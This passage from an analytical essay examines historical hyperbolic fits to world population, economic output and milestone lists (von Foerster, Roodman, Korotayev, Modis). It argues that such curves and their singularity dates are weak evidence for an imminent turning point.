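Even the 3130 figure overstates how well a forecaster in 1700 could have done, because he would not have had modern reconstructions of ancient populations. Yakovenko also chose 1700 as the dividing line after seeing what came next. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. Whatever the cause, no one could have told from the earlier population figures that growth was about to shift to a faster path.

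Errors in the other direction were also possible. Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since farming began would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

The 1960 paper seems to have fit two thousand years with a single curve partly because its population estimates for antiquity were low. Its formula gives 95 million people at the time of Christ, while Yakovenko's curve, which follows present-day estimates, gives about 190 million. If the formula had been off by half at just one of the 24 data points, that alone would have raised the root mean square deviation to 10 percent. The deviation was 7 percent, so the paper's early estimates must have been much lower than today's. With low figures for antiquity, the slow growth before 1700 and the fast growth after it can look like one accelerating trend.

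The data up to 2000 do not single out Yakovenko's own date of 2030, so it is weaker confirmation of 2026 than it looks. He reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on those data, and that each gave a decent fit with a slightly different exponent (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14). He prefers 2030 because the later dates don't fit the slowdown after 2000 when he rounds off the hyperbola in his way. His date therefore depends on how he models the end of the trend as well as on the trend itself.

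The fit by Bellina and colleagues moves the date much further, to 2084. They require their hyperbola to pass through the actual population of 2020, and they state an error of 0.6 years, although their date is 57 years later than the one forecast in 1960. Their curve also implies an increase of about 120 million people in the next year, which they describe as in line with actual growth. But they put actual growth between 2020 and 2023 at 75 million a year, so their curve is already growing too fast.

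### When did the trend break?

Scott Alexander writes in his blog essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961 because couples had begun to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. He thinks more people produce more inventions, which then support more people, so he concludes that economic growth stopped accelerating for the same reason. He adds that AI could restart the process if money could buy artificial researchers, as it once fed human ones.

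Whether 1960 is the right year depends on what we measure. The percentage growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). In the mid-1970s it dropped below the rate the formula required. Population itself dropped below the formula's prediction in the 1990s, and Yakovenko, who plots 1/N, finds that the points depart from his straight line after 2000. Alexander is right about when the acceleration ended, but population did not fall below the curve in 1961, and the totals alone would have shown nothing wrong for another thirty years.

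Cohen says of von Foerster that "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The close fit could not have warned him, because the figures up to 1958 were just as probable if growth was about to peak as if it was going to accelerate for another forty years (a Bayes factor of about 1). To tell these possibilities apart, he needed evidence about why people have children, which the paper did not include.

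The curve did provide a good argument for a more modest conclusion, that this acceleration would end within the lifetimes of most people alive in 1960. The curve's growth rate is 0.99/(T − t), which passes 4 percent a year in 2002. If 4 percent is about the most that the world could manage, with very large families and few early deaths, then population had to leave the curve by 2002, within 42 years of the paper, and could leave it earlier. A reader in 1960 could have worked this out without knowing anything about contraception or the education of women. But the argument didn't show whether the acceleration would end through famine, war or smaller families, or what would follow.

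The people of the 1960s did live through a turning point. They saw the fastest population growth in history, and the rate has since fallen by about half. For growth to return to 2 percent a year, birth rates would have to rise again across most of the world, so the peak may well be unique. But von Foerster's formula predicted that growth would keep accelerating until 2026. Anyone who took it as evidence that the generation of 1960 was special would have been right by accident, because they would have expected growth to speed up when it was about to peak and slow down.

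### The next turning point

Forecasters have now turned to the date at which world population will stop growing. Yakovenko obtains one by rounding off his hyperbola:

N = C/√((T − t)² + τ²)

This formula is almost the same as C/(T − t) when t is far from T. Near T, the extra term τ² keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the population peaks instead of going to infinity. With τ = 32 years, the peak comes in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. In the United Nations projection, it comes more than fifty years later, in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion.

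The forecast population declines after 2030 because the formula is symmetrical around that year. The population has to fall as fast as it rose, and in 2062 it returns to the 5.82 billion that the curve gives for 1998. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the same hyperbola with a different function and got a population that levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects that function because it requires growth in absolute numbers to be fastest on the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity. Kapitza put the fastest growth at 2007 and later at 2000, too early for a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. This is evidence against Kapitza's version but only weak support for Yakovenko's.

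Yakovenko argues that growth must leave the hyperbola within about a human lifespan of T, and so he calls the present "completely unprecedented in human history". But his curve puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, at about 1.6 percent a year. Growth actually peaked some 35 years earlier, at above 2 percent. The curve follows the population totals since 1700 very closely, but its date is wrong for the one turning point in population growth that we can already check.

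Yakovenko's forecast of a peak in 2030 also looks doubtful. From 8.06 billion in 2023, the population could grow by only about 170 million before reaching his maximum, which would take a little over two years at 75 million a year. The figure of 8.3 billion for November 2026 is above that maximum, although United Nations counts run slightly higher than the World Bank series he fitted. He allows that the peak could come a decade or two after 2030, and says that such a delay would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is true, but the delay could also be most of a generation.

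The United Nations' date for the population peak is better grounded, since the fall in fertility behind it has already happened, but it is also uncertain. Yakovenko notes that revisions between 2017 and 2022 moved the expected peak closer to the present, and he expects it to keep moving. Pielke and his colleagues attribute nearly all the variance in long-run population projections to the choice of model and only about 2 percent to the assumptions about fertility. Those shares depend on which models are compared, and there is good reason to leave out a hyperbola that was 39 billion people too high by 2023.

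## Does the history of economic growth point to a break in this century?

World population fell below its hyperbolic trend, but growth in world output slowed much less. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to about $74 trillion a year in 1990 dollars. Several researchers have therefore looked for the same pattern of acceleration in output, and some of their curves go to infinity around the middle of this century.

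### More people, more ideas

The theory behind most of these curves comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, though only one can use a particular plough. A larger population has more people who might come up with such ideas, so technology should improve faster. Better technology raises output, and through most of history people used the extra output to raise more children rather than to live better. The population therefore grew and produced more ideas.

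This feedback produces a hyperbola. Suppose that output is A × P^α, where A is the level of technology and P is the population. The exponent α is less than 1, because land is limited and each extra farmer adds less than the one before. If income per person stays at subsistence, output divided by P is constant, so A must grow in proportion to P^(1 − α). Now let technology grow at a rate of g × P, in proportion to the number of people who might have ideas. Then

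growth rate of population = g × P / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which gives essentially the curve that von Foerster and his students fitted.

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back to one million BC. He calculated the growth rate between successive estimates and measured how it varied with population, P, assuming that the rate is proportional to P^B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows the simple hyperbola if B is 1. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives Kremer's estimate of B from the data up to 1960 as 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. If the figures are right, this estimate rules out exponential growth over the whole million years. It does not show that growth sped up steadily, because a long period of slow growth followed by a single jump near the end would also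 give a positive B.

### Roodman's forecast

David Roodman wrote that paper at Open Philanthropy, together with a less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He applied the theory to output and added chance. In rough form, his equation is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s sets the overall speed and δ allows for steady losses, such as machines wearing out. The shocks stand for events like the Black Death. Their effects last, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth.

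Roodman's data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They begin with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total output of $1.6 billion. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a constant, and they add little information to the population series.

Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, less than half of Kremer's but clearly above zero, so his curve has a singularity date. The median date is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. Karnofsky summarises the result as explosive growth by 2043–2065. The earlier year matches a figure in the post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, where Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson interprets the model as giving a 50 percent chance that output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

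Almost all of this precision comes from starting in 2019. When Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE, the median year of the explosion was 1527, and individual runs differed by thousands of years. In one set of 20 runs, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. So even if the model is right, nobody in 10,000 BCE could have predicted that the explosion would come near our own time.

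Roodman also made backdated forecasts. For 14 dates from 1600 onwards, he fitted the model to the earlier data only, simulated many paths from the previous observation and checked where the actual figure fell among them. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier growth. If the model were right, three consecutive results above the 90th percentile would occur among 14 dates only about 1 percent of the time. The four figures since 1990 have all been low compared with the simulations. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

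These tests cover only forecasts made one observation ahead, so they do not show what singularity date a forecaster would have found in 1700 or 1900. But we can check the date against the growth rate, as we did for population. On a smooth curve with B = 0.55, the growth rate is 1/(0.55 × years left before the singularity). With 28 years left in 2019, output should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year. It grew by an average of 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, which would put the singularity in the late 2060s. The date also moves a year later for every year in which growth does not speed up.

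To stay on the curve, output would have had to rise by about 70 percent between 2019 and 2026, or nearly 8 percent a year. The world economy has grown far more slowly. Roodman posted the technical paper again in May 2026 with the same median of 2047, but that estimate still uses data ending in 2019. The model's random shocks allow for slow decades, so the last few years do not refute it, but they should push the median later.

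### Two other fits

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, give a date of 2052 ± 10 for both population and the economy. That looks like independent support for Roodman's date, but their individual fits vary more than the margin suggests:

| Data | Curve | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| World population, years 0–1998 | Plain | 2078 |
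| World population, years 0–1998 | With oscillations, best fit | 2056 |
| World population, years 0–1998 | With oscillations, second-best fit | 2079 |
| S&P share index, 1871–2000 | Plain | 2067 |
| Dow Jones share index, 1790–2000 | Plain | 2068 |
| Dow Jones share index, 1790–2000 | With oscillations | 2053 |

The plain curves all give dates after 2062, the end of the stated range. The earlier dates come from adding oscillations that become faster as the singularity approaches. The oscillations make the curves fit the population data much better, but they also add free parameters. Johansen and Sornette got the margin of 10 years by refitting the population curve after removing a few observations from either end. One of their eight fits gave a significantly different answer, and they left it out of the range. That fit used data only up to 1970, so it was the closest of the eight to a real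 backdated forecast.

For world output itself, Johansen and Sornette tried the dates 2040, 2050 and 2060 rather than estimating one, and all three fitted satisfactorily. Their early output figures, like Roodman's, depend on population estimates, so the agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

The Dow has since fallen short of Johansen and Sornette's curve, which put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. It did not close above 40,000 until May 2024. Johansen and Sornette had warned against trusting the curve close to the singularity. They also treat the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition has begun, since real systems never reach infinity. Their theory is therefore hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth would support it.

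*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Roodman about where the past trend broke. It plots 1/output against time and finds a straight line from the year 1000 to 1955, with no effect from the industrial revolution, followed by slower, roughly exponential growth. The method makes a nineteenth-century break hard to see, because output was by then so large that 1/output was close to zero, and even a 50 percent error would barely move a point on the chart.

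### How good are the early figures?

All the growth models fitted to thousands of years of data depend on estimates of ancient populations. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well.

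A rough calculation shows that whether population growth accelerated between the beginning of farming and about 1600 depends on the estimate of population 2,000 years ago. Roodman puts the population in 10,000 BCE at 4 million. Johansen and Sornette estimate that it was about 300 million 2,000 years ago and say that it then took more than 1,600 years to double. Getting from 4 million to 300 million takes 6.2 doublings, or one every 1,600 years, so on these figures growth did not accelerate. If the population 2,000 years ago was instead about 190 million, as on Yakovenko's curve, it doubled every 1,800 years before the time of Christ and roughly every 1,000 years afterwards, which is a substantial acceleration.

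Garfinkel also estimated B from the population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth but excludes Kremer's estimate. He puts little weight on this result because the data are so unreliable. His better evidence comes from archaeologists who use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a measure of population. In several regions they found bursts of growth within a particular millennium, around the time that intensive agriculture began there.

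In reply, Paul Christiano agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but he did not think this favoured separate jumps. He argued that a model with three exponential phases should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters to adjust, and he said that it fits the period after 1500 terribly. He also distrusted the radiocarbon evidence, because people leave different remains once they take up farming. Garfinkel had listed many differences between agricultural and industrial societies, including energy, education, institutions and organised research. Christiano answered that having so many differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain, since they would all have to change together.

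Garfinkel responded that they did change within a few centuries, and that some changes could have caused others. High wages in England, for instance, gave manufacturers a reason to invent labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines worth running. He added that a transition lasting several centuries would also look gradual in the data after 1500. The arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, a one-off event, probably caused part of the population growth in that period.

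Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He also objected that Garfinkel never specified how random errors arise in either description, which leaves no strict way to decide which one fits better. But Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. The economic historian DeLong (2013) holds that view in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, and places the break in the long nineteenth century.

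In his response to the debate, *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. That seems too strong a claim for the figures before 1500, which are about as probable under either description and so give a Bayes factor close to 1. The case for a long-run law then rests mostly on the acceleration between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century, a single episode that Garfinkel's transition is meant to explain.

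### When would the next phase begin?

The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out a version of the rival description in 2000, modelling two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials. Each starts at a different level and grows at its own constant rate, so one that starts small but grows fast can stay negligible for a very long time before it overtakes the others. The three that have dominated so far correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry.

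An exponential has no singularity date, so Hanson had to forecast the next phase from the earlier changes between phases. If, to use an invented figure, the doubling time fell 200-fold at each change, a world economy that now doubles in about 19 years would double in about 35 days in the next phase. Hanson himself estimated days or weeks, and concluded that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century". AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that Hanson's description implies slower growth during the present phase than continuous acceleration would, but possibly a much faster phase afterwards.

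With only two past changes to extrapolate from, we have very little basis for estimating the date or size of a third. Roodman also objects that, taken literally, Hanson's model implies that the beginnings of every later revolution were present among our ancestors two million years ago. And the model does not explain how the state of the economy at one time leads to faster growth later.

Christiano suggests a looser rule, in which each doubling of output brings some significant chance of acceleration. Suppose that chance is 10 percent. In the farming era, population and output took about 1,600 years to double, so a generation would have had a 0.2 percent chance of living through an acceleration. Output now doubles about 1.6 times per generation, so the chance would be 15 percent.

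So if breaks depend on doublings, people alive now are far more likely to see one than people in most of history were. But if no break happened in this generation, the next would have the same 15 percent chance, and so would the one after that. The rule makes the present era unusual but doesn't single out the present generation. Garfinkel also thinks that two past jumps would reasonably lead us to give more than a 50 percent chance to at least one more jump, with no limit on when it comes.

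### Eighty more centuries

Karnofsky has another argument that the present phase must end. In *This Can't Go On*, a 2021 post on his blog, he says that the current growth rate cannot last more than about another 8,000 years. His reasoning is the same as in MacAskill's calculation of output per atom. If growth continued at 2 percent a year, each atom in the galaxy would by then have to support dozens of economies the size of today's.

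This limit is hard to dispute, but it does not narrow down much when the growth phase will end. Eighty centuries contain about 267 generations. If the end is equally likely to fall in any of them, the chance that it falls in the present one is about 0.4 percent. Raising that to 10 percent would require further evidence with a Bayes factor of 30. Faster growth brings the limit closer, but even at 3.7 percent a year it is about 44 centuries, or 145 generations, away.

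Whether the growth phase is brief compared with human history depends on when that history starts. Karnofsky puts its length at 50,000 to about 5 million years, depending on how one defines humans. Fast growth has lasted two centuries so far. If it lasted 80 more centuries, the whole phase would take up less than 0.2 percent of the longer span but 16 percent of the shorter one. Growth could also fade so gradually that no generation would live through a break. Karnofsky adds that if the old acceleration resumed, the economy could reach its limits within this century. That date would depend on the acceleration, since the existence of a limit shows only that the acceleration cannot go on for long.

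### Could growth accelerate again?

Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. In one generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6. Output then grows ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps accelerating because a richer economy invests more in technology.

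The standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady rather than explosive growth because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates whatever happens to output. Roodman found that when all the inputs depend on output, steady growth is almost never stable. But when he added natural resources that production uses up, output exploded and then collapsed.

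The question then is why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reviewed the arguments for and against expecting growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100, which would double output in less than three years. Open Philanthropy took up the subject because Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that raises world growth to 20–30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate.

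Davidson, like Alexander, thinks the feedback ended when families became smaller. In the models he finds most plausible, new ideas become harder to find, so growth stays steady only if the number of people looking for them keeps rising. These models do not predict faster growth since 1880, but they do predict acceleration if extra output again produces extra workers, as Alexander suggested AI might allow.

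The United States is a difficult case for this explanation. Its population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, yet income per person grew by a steady 1.7 percent a year on average. If population growth sets the pace of ideas, income growth should have slowed too. A country can borrow ideas from the rest of the world and put a larger share of its people into research, which may partly explain why it didn't. But without a convincing theory of why growth has been steady, we can't say how long it will stay that way.

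Davidson concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible, and that economics gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century. This is a weaker claim than a forecast of explosive growth, and the main objection to such a forecast is that growth has been fairly stable for the last two centuries. Roodman adds that people need time to adopt new inventions, which rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown deserves more weight, and notes that machines able to replace human labour could remove the biological limits on growth.

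Growth has so far shown little sign of accelerating in the countries with the most advanced technology. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* tested Ray Kurzweil's earlier forecasts of rapid growth against American data and found that growth had stayed on trend. It lists only two years with growth above 3.5 percent, and attributes the first, 2004, to the housing bubble and the second, 2021, to the recovery from COVID-19.

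This is weaker evidence against an approaching explosion than it seems. Christiano describes an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. If it doubles every two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth when it makes up a tenth of the economy. Six years earlier, it would have made up about an eightieth and added only about 0.6 points, which is hard to tell from an ordinary good year. We would therefore get only a few years' warning from national growth figures, and the economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests based on other signs.

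## Can the choice of milestones create the appearance of a turning point?

Some writers look for an acceleration from the formation of the galaxy to the present, a much longer period than any population or output series covers. Nobody can measure one quantity over that whole period, so they take the dates of important events and check whether the intervals between them get shorter.

### What the charts plot

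The best-known chart of this kind is the "Countdown to Singularity" in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point is a milestone, such as the first mammals or the invention of agriculture. Its horizontal position shows how long ago it happened, and its height shows the number of years until the next milestone. For example, agriculture began 11,000 years ago and the next milestone, the wheel and writing, came 4,907 years ago, so the point for agriculture has a height of 6,093 years. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of a few decades.

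Kurzweil's data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who later became one of his critics. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combines 302 dates from 13 lists, whose sources include the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The version Kurzweil used has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

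The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the inverse of each gap between successive events, giving a rate in events per year. A gap of 125 years, for instance, becomes 0.008 events per year.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to each list. Bellina and colleagues quote the results as

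Modis's list: events per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: events per year = 1.886/(2027 − t)

where t is the calendar year, with years BC counted as negative. For 1829, 200 years before the singularity date, the formula for Modis's list gives about one milestone per century. For AD 29, 2,000 years before it, the formula gives about one per thousand years.

### Korotayev's argument from agreement

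Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their events. He began to take the lists seriously only when he found that nearly the same formula fitted both. Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, did not know of each other's lists and had no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

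Yet both fits have an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.999. When Korotayev let the exponent on the time left vary, it came out at 1.003 for Modis's list and 1.01 for Panov's, close to the exponent of exactly 1 in a simple hyperbola. The 1960 formula for world population has nearly the same exponent and singularity date. Korotayev concludes that a simple law has described the growth of complexity on Earth for about four billion years. He does not expect progress to explode around 2029, because population growth stopped following its own hyperbola decades before the singularity date. He thinks a general slowdown has already begun.

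### How a list can produce its own turning point

Now suppose that there is no such law, and that events crowd near the present only because people remember recent ones better. Someone listing the milestones of history might then include a few from the last hundred years, a few more from the last thousand, a few more from the last ten thousand, and so on. Say that the compiler includes m events for every factor of ten in age. Each event is then younger than the one before it by the same factor, r = 10^(1/m). After an event of age a comes one of age a/r, so the gap between them is a − a/r, and

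events per year = 1/gap = k/a, with k = r/(r − 1)

The age of an event is T − t, where T is the year in which the compiler draws up the list. Therefore

events per year = k/(T − t)

This is the formula Korotayev fitted, except that the singularity date is the year the list was compiled. The constants are also close to his. Three events per factor of ten give k = 1.87, and three and a half give 2.07.

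In the simplest case, each event on the list is half as old as the one before, so k equals 2. The table gives two invented lists of this kind, one for a compiler in 1500 and one for a compiler in 2000.

| Age when compiled | Date in the list of 1500 | Date in the list of 2000 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1700 BC | 1200 BC | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 100 BC | AD 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 700 | 1200 | 400 |
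| 400 | 1100 | 1600 | 200 |
| 200 | 1300 | 1800 | 100 |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 | 50 |
| 50 | 1450 | 1950 | |

The compiler in 1500 sees the gaps between milestones shrink from 1,600 years to 50. If they keep halving, the next milestones fall in 1475, 1487 and 1494, and infinitely many arrive by 1500. The compiler in 2000 does the same calculation and gets a turning point in 2000.

The close fits do not count against this explanation. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the event's age. In Modis's list, the gaps are between 34 and 90 percent of the age, while the ages range from 10 billion years down to 50 years. Scatter in the gaps hardly affects the fit over such a wide range, so R² is bound to be high. Someone who picked 27 dates uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale would typically get an R² of about 0.97.

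The lists suggest that compilers space events in ways that have little to do with history. Modis sorted his 302 dates into intervals that get longer further back in time, and chose the intervals so that each would contain one cluster of dates. This pushes the combined list towards even spacing on a logarithmic scale. Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second represents about 475 years. His last eleven entries are all 400 to 500 years apart, roughly one per second, so his list shows no acceleration over the past 4,800 years. Modis treats this as a distortion caused by the calendar format. He is surely right, and the distortion shows how easily a format can determine the apparent rate of events.

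The singularity date depends almost entirely on the last few events. Moving the date by 30 years changes the time between the invention of agriculture and the singularity by about 0.3 percent, and for events in the age of the dinosaurs the change is far too small to detect. The last gap in Panov's list runs from the information revolution of 1950 to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. That gap alone gives a singularity date of 1950 + 1.886 × 41 = 2027. If Panov had chosen a final event in 1975, the date would have been 1997. The most recent events in Modis's list are also the least independent, because he supplied the twentieth-century milestones himself after finding that nearly all the other compilers had neglected the period.

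The simplest version of the objection does not explain why the fitted dates fall about 25 years after Modis and Panov compiled their lists, shortly after 2000. Compilers may hesitate to call an event a milestone when it is only a few years old, and leaving out such events makes the last gap longer and the singularity date later. A real slowdown in history would have the same effect.

### Does the agreement answer the objection?

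Modis and Panov used different sources, but they could still have had the same habit of spacing events, and they shared a present and much of their knowledge of the past. If they both spaced events evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before the present, their lists would follow nearly the same hyperbola, with a singularity near their own time. If Korotayev's law were real, the lists would also agree. The agreement is therefore about as probable either way, and its Bayes factor is close to 1.

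Modis and Panov chose different events, which seems to count against the law. Two people who independently list the world's highest mountains should name mostly the same ones. If they named different ones, but the heights in both lists followed the same formula, we would suspect that the formula came from how they chose the mountains.

Korotayev finds further support in a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who reports that human population grew by roughly the same factor, about 2.8, between each of Panov's events and the next. But on a hyperbola, population grows by the same factor by which the time left shrinks. Any list in which the time left shrinks by a constant factor from one event to the next would therefore give this result, whatever the events were. Bellina and colleagues also object to equating the two trends, because the hyperbola describes the *number* of people in one case and the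 *rate* of milestones in the other.

Some writers have overstated how much independent sources agree. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a turning point near the middle of the century. According to Korotayev, the Australian, Graeme Snooks, did not calculate a date, Kurzweil did not extrapolate the hyperbola, and Panov's own method gave 2004. Kurzweil claimed 15 independent sources for his charts. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that two of the 15 relied heavily on twelve others, and that one more was just an average of 13 of those 14.

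A better test would use lists that people drew up centuries ago. A real hyperbola has the same singularity date for every observer, so if Korotayev is right, a list from 1500 or 1800 should also point to the 2020s, allowing for errors in its dates. If the objection is right, the list should point to its own time. Cutting off a modern list at 1500 would not work, because a modern compiler chose the events.

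Modis's successive lists allow a small test of this kind. In 2002 he fitted a logistic curve and found that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he uses a newer list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. The fitted peak now falls between the internet in 1995 and AI, at about 2015 if we interpolate. In 24 years, the peak has moved about 25 years later. The comparison is rough because the newer list covers only human history, but we would expect this shift if the peak moved with the date the list was compiled.

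The objection is compatible with a real acceleration in history. Population and output grew much faster after 1800 than before, and the figures for this growth do not depend on anyone's view of which events were important. But milestone charts would look much the same with or without a real acceleration, so they add very little to that evidence.

### Modis's case for a slowdown

Kurzweil's chart uses Modis's data, but Modis expects milestones to become rarer. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all major milestones are about equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then a constant divided by the gap before the next one. Modis describes this as a measure of the complexity each event added, but he measured only the gaps, so closely spaced dates count as growing complexity by definition.

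Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number instead of its date. The exponential curve rises by a constant percentage per milestone, which makes it a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time. On this curve, the gaps after the internet would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all milestones would have happened by 2026. On the logistic curve, the gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis preferred the logistic because it fitted slightly better and because the exponential forecast seemed absurd. In an update twenty years later, also called *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential curve did not appear. This is evidence against the exponential, although Modis himself again decided what counted as a milestone.

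Modis also has reasons to reject a singularity that do not depend on the lists of milestones. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve. By the time an S-curve has clearly fallen behind the exponential it resembled, it has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling, so it can grow only about sevenfold from there. He also thinks that societies curb runaway trends, as they did with road deaths and AIDS. His 2002 paper adds that a network with too many connections adapts badly, so complexity may limit itself.

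These are sensible reasons to expect individual trends to level off, but we can't use them to predict when. In 2005 Modis forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 percent of people to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years, and it has since risen far above that. He also concluded from the symmetry of his logistic fit to the milestones that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years left. The curve can't support that conclusion, because its midpoint depends on a few dates in the twentieth century. Modis himself wrote in 2006 that the uncertainties were too great to take these fits seriously.

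Both curves make people born in the mid-1940s special. On the exponential, they would live to see all the change that could ever take place, and on the logistic, they would live through the fastest change in the history of the universe. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that one can read Modis's data as either the first half of an S-curve or a run-up to a singularity. Both readings require the crowding of events near the present to be real. If it comes from how people compile lists, the data support neither turning point.

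### Choosing the curve and counting the attempts

Fitting any trend means choosing the series, the start date, the end date and the type of curve. Even with just a few milestone lists, these choices have produced turning points almost two centuries apart. The 13 events in the table below come from a book by Richard Coren, which Modis used to check his own result.

| List | Fitted by | Type of date | Date |
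|---|---|---|---|
| Coren | Modis | Logistic midpoint | 1860 |
| Modis | Modis | Logistic midpoint | 1990 |
| Modis | Korotayev | Singularity | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | Singularity | 2058 |
| Panov | Panov | Singularity | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | Singularity | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | Singularity | 2016 |

Modis described 1860 as being in "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990, though the dates are more than four generations apart. He added that such agreement had to be partly luck.

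Korotayev was impressed that his two dates were only two years apart. Bellina and colleagues fitted hyperbolas to the same lists and got dates 42 years apart, with stated errors of 18 years for Modis's list and 3 for Panov's. About half of that difference arose because they mistakenly counted the ages in Modis's list back from 2020, when Modis had counted most of them from 2000. Their date of 2058 for his list should therefore be about 2038. The rest arose because they made each curve pass exactly through the last gap in the list. They conclude that the date depends strongly on where the data end, and that a reliable estimate is almost impossible.

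Forecasters who can try many combinations are likely to find a striking result by chance. Suppose someone examines 20 unrelated trends, none of which contains a real turning point, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to have one. The chance that none seems to have one is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent.

Looking at many trends greatly weakens the evidence from a striking result. Suppose a real turning point would be certain to produce such a result. In a single trend chosen beforehand, a striking result then has a Bayes factor of 1/0.05 = 20, which would raise the probability of a turning point from 1 percent to 17 percent. If the forecaster looked at 20 trends and we learn only that at least one was striking, the Bayes factor is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and the probability rises to only 1.6 percent.

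Five series, two start dates and two types of curve easily give 20 attempts. Fits to the same series tend to give similar answers, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than 64 percent. But agreement among such fits is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

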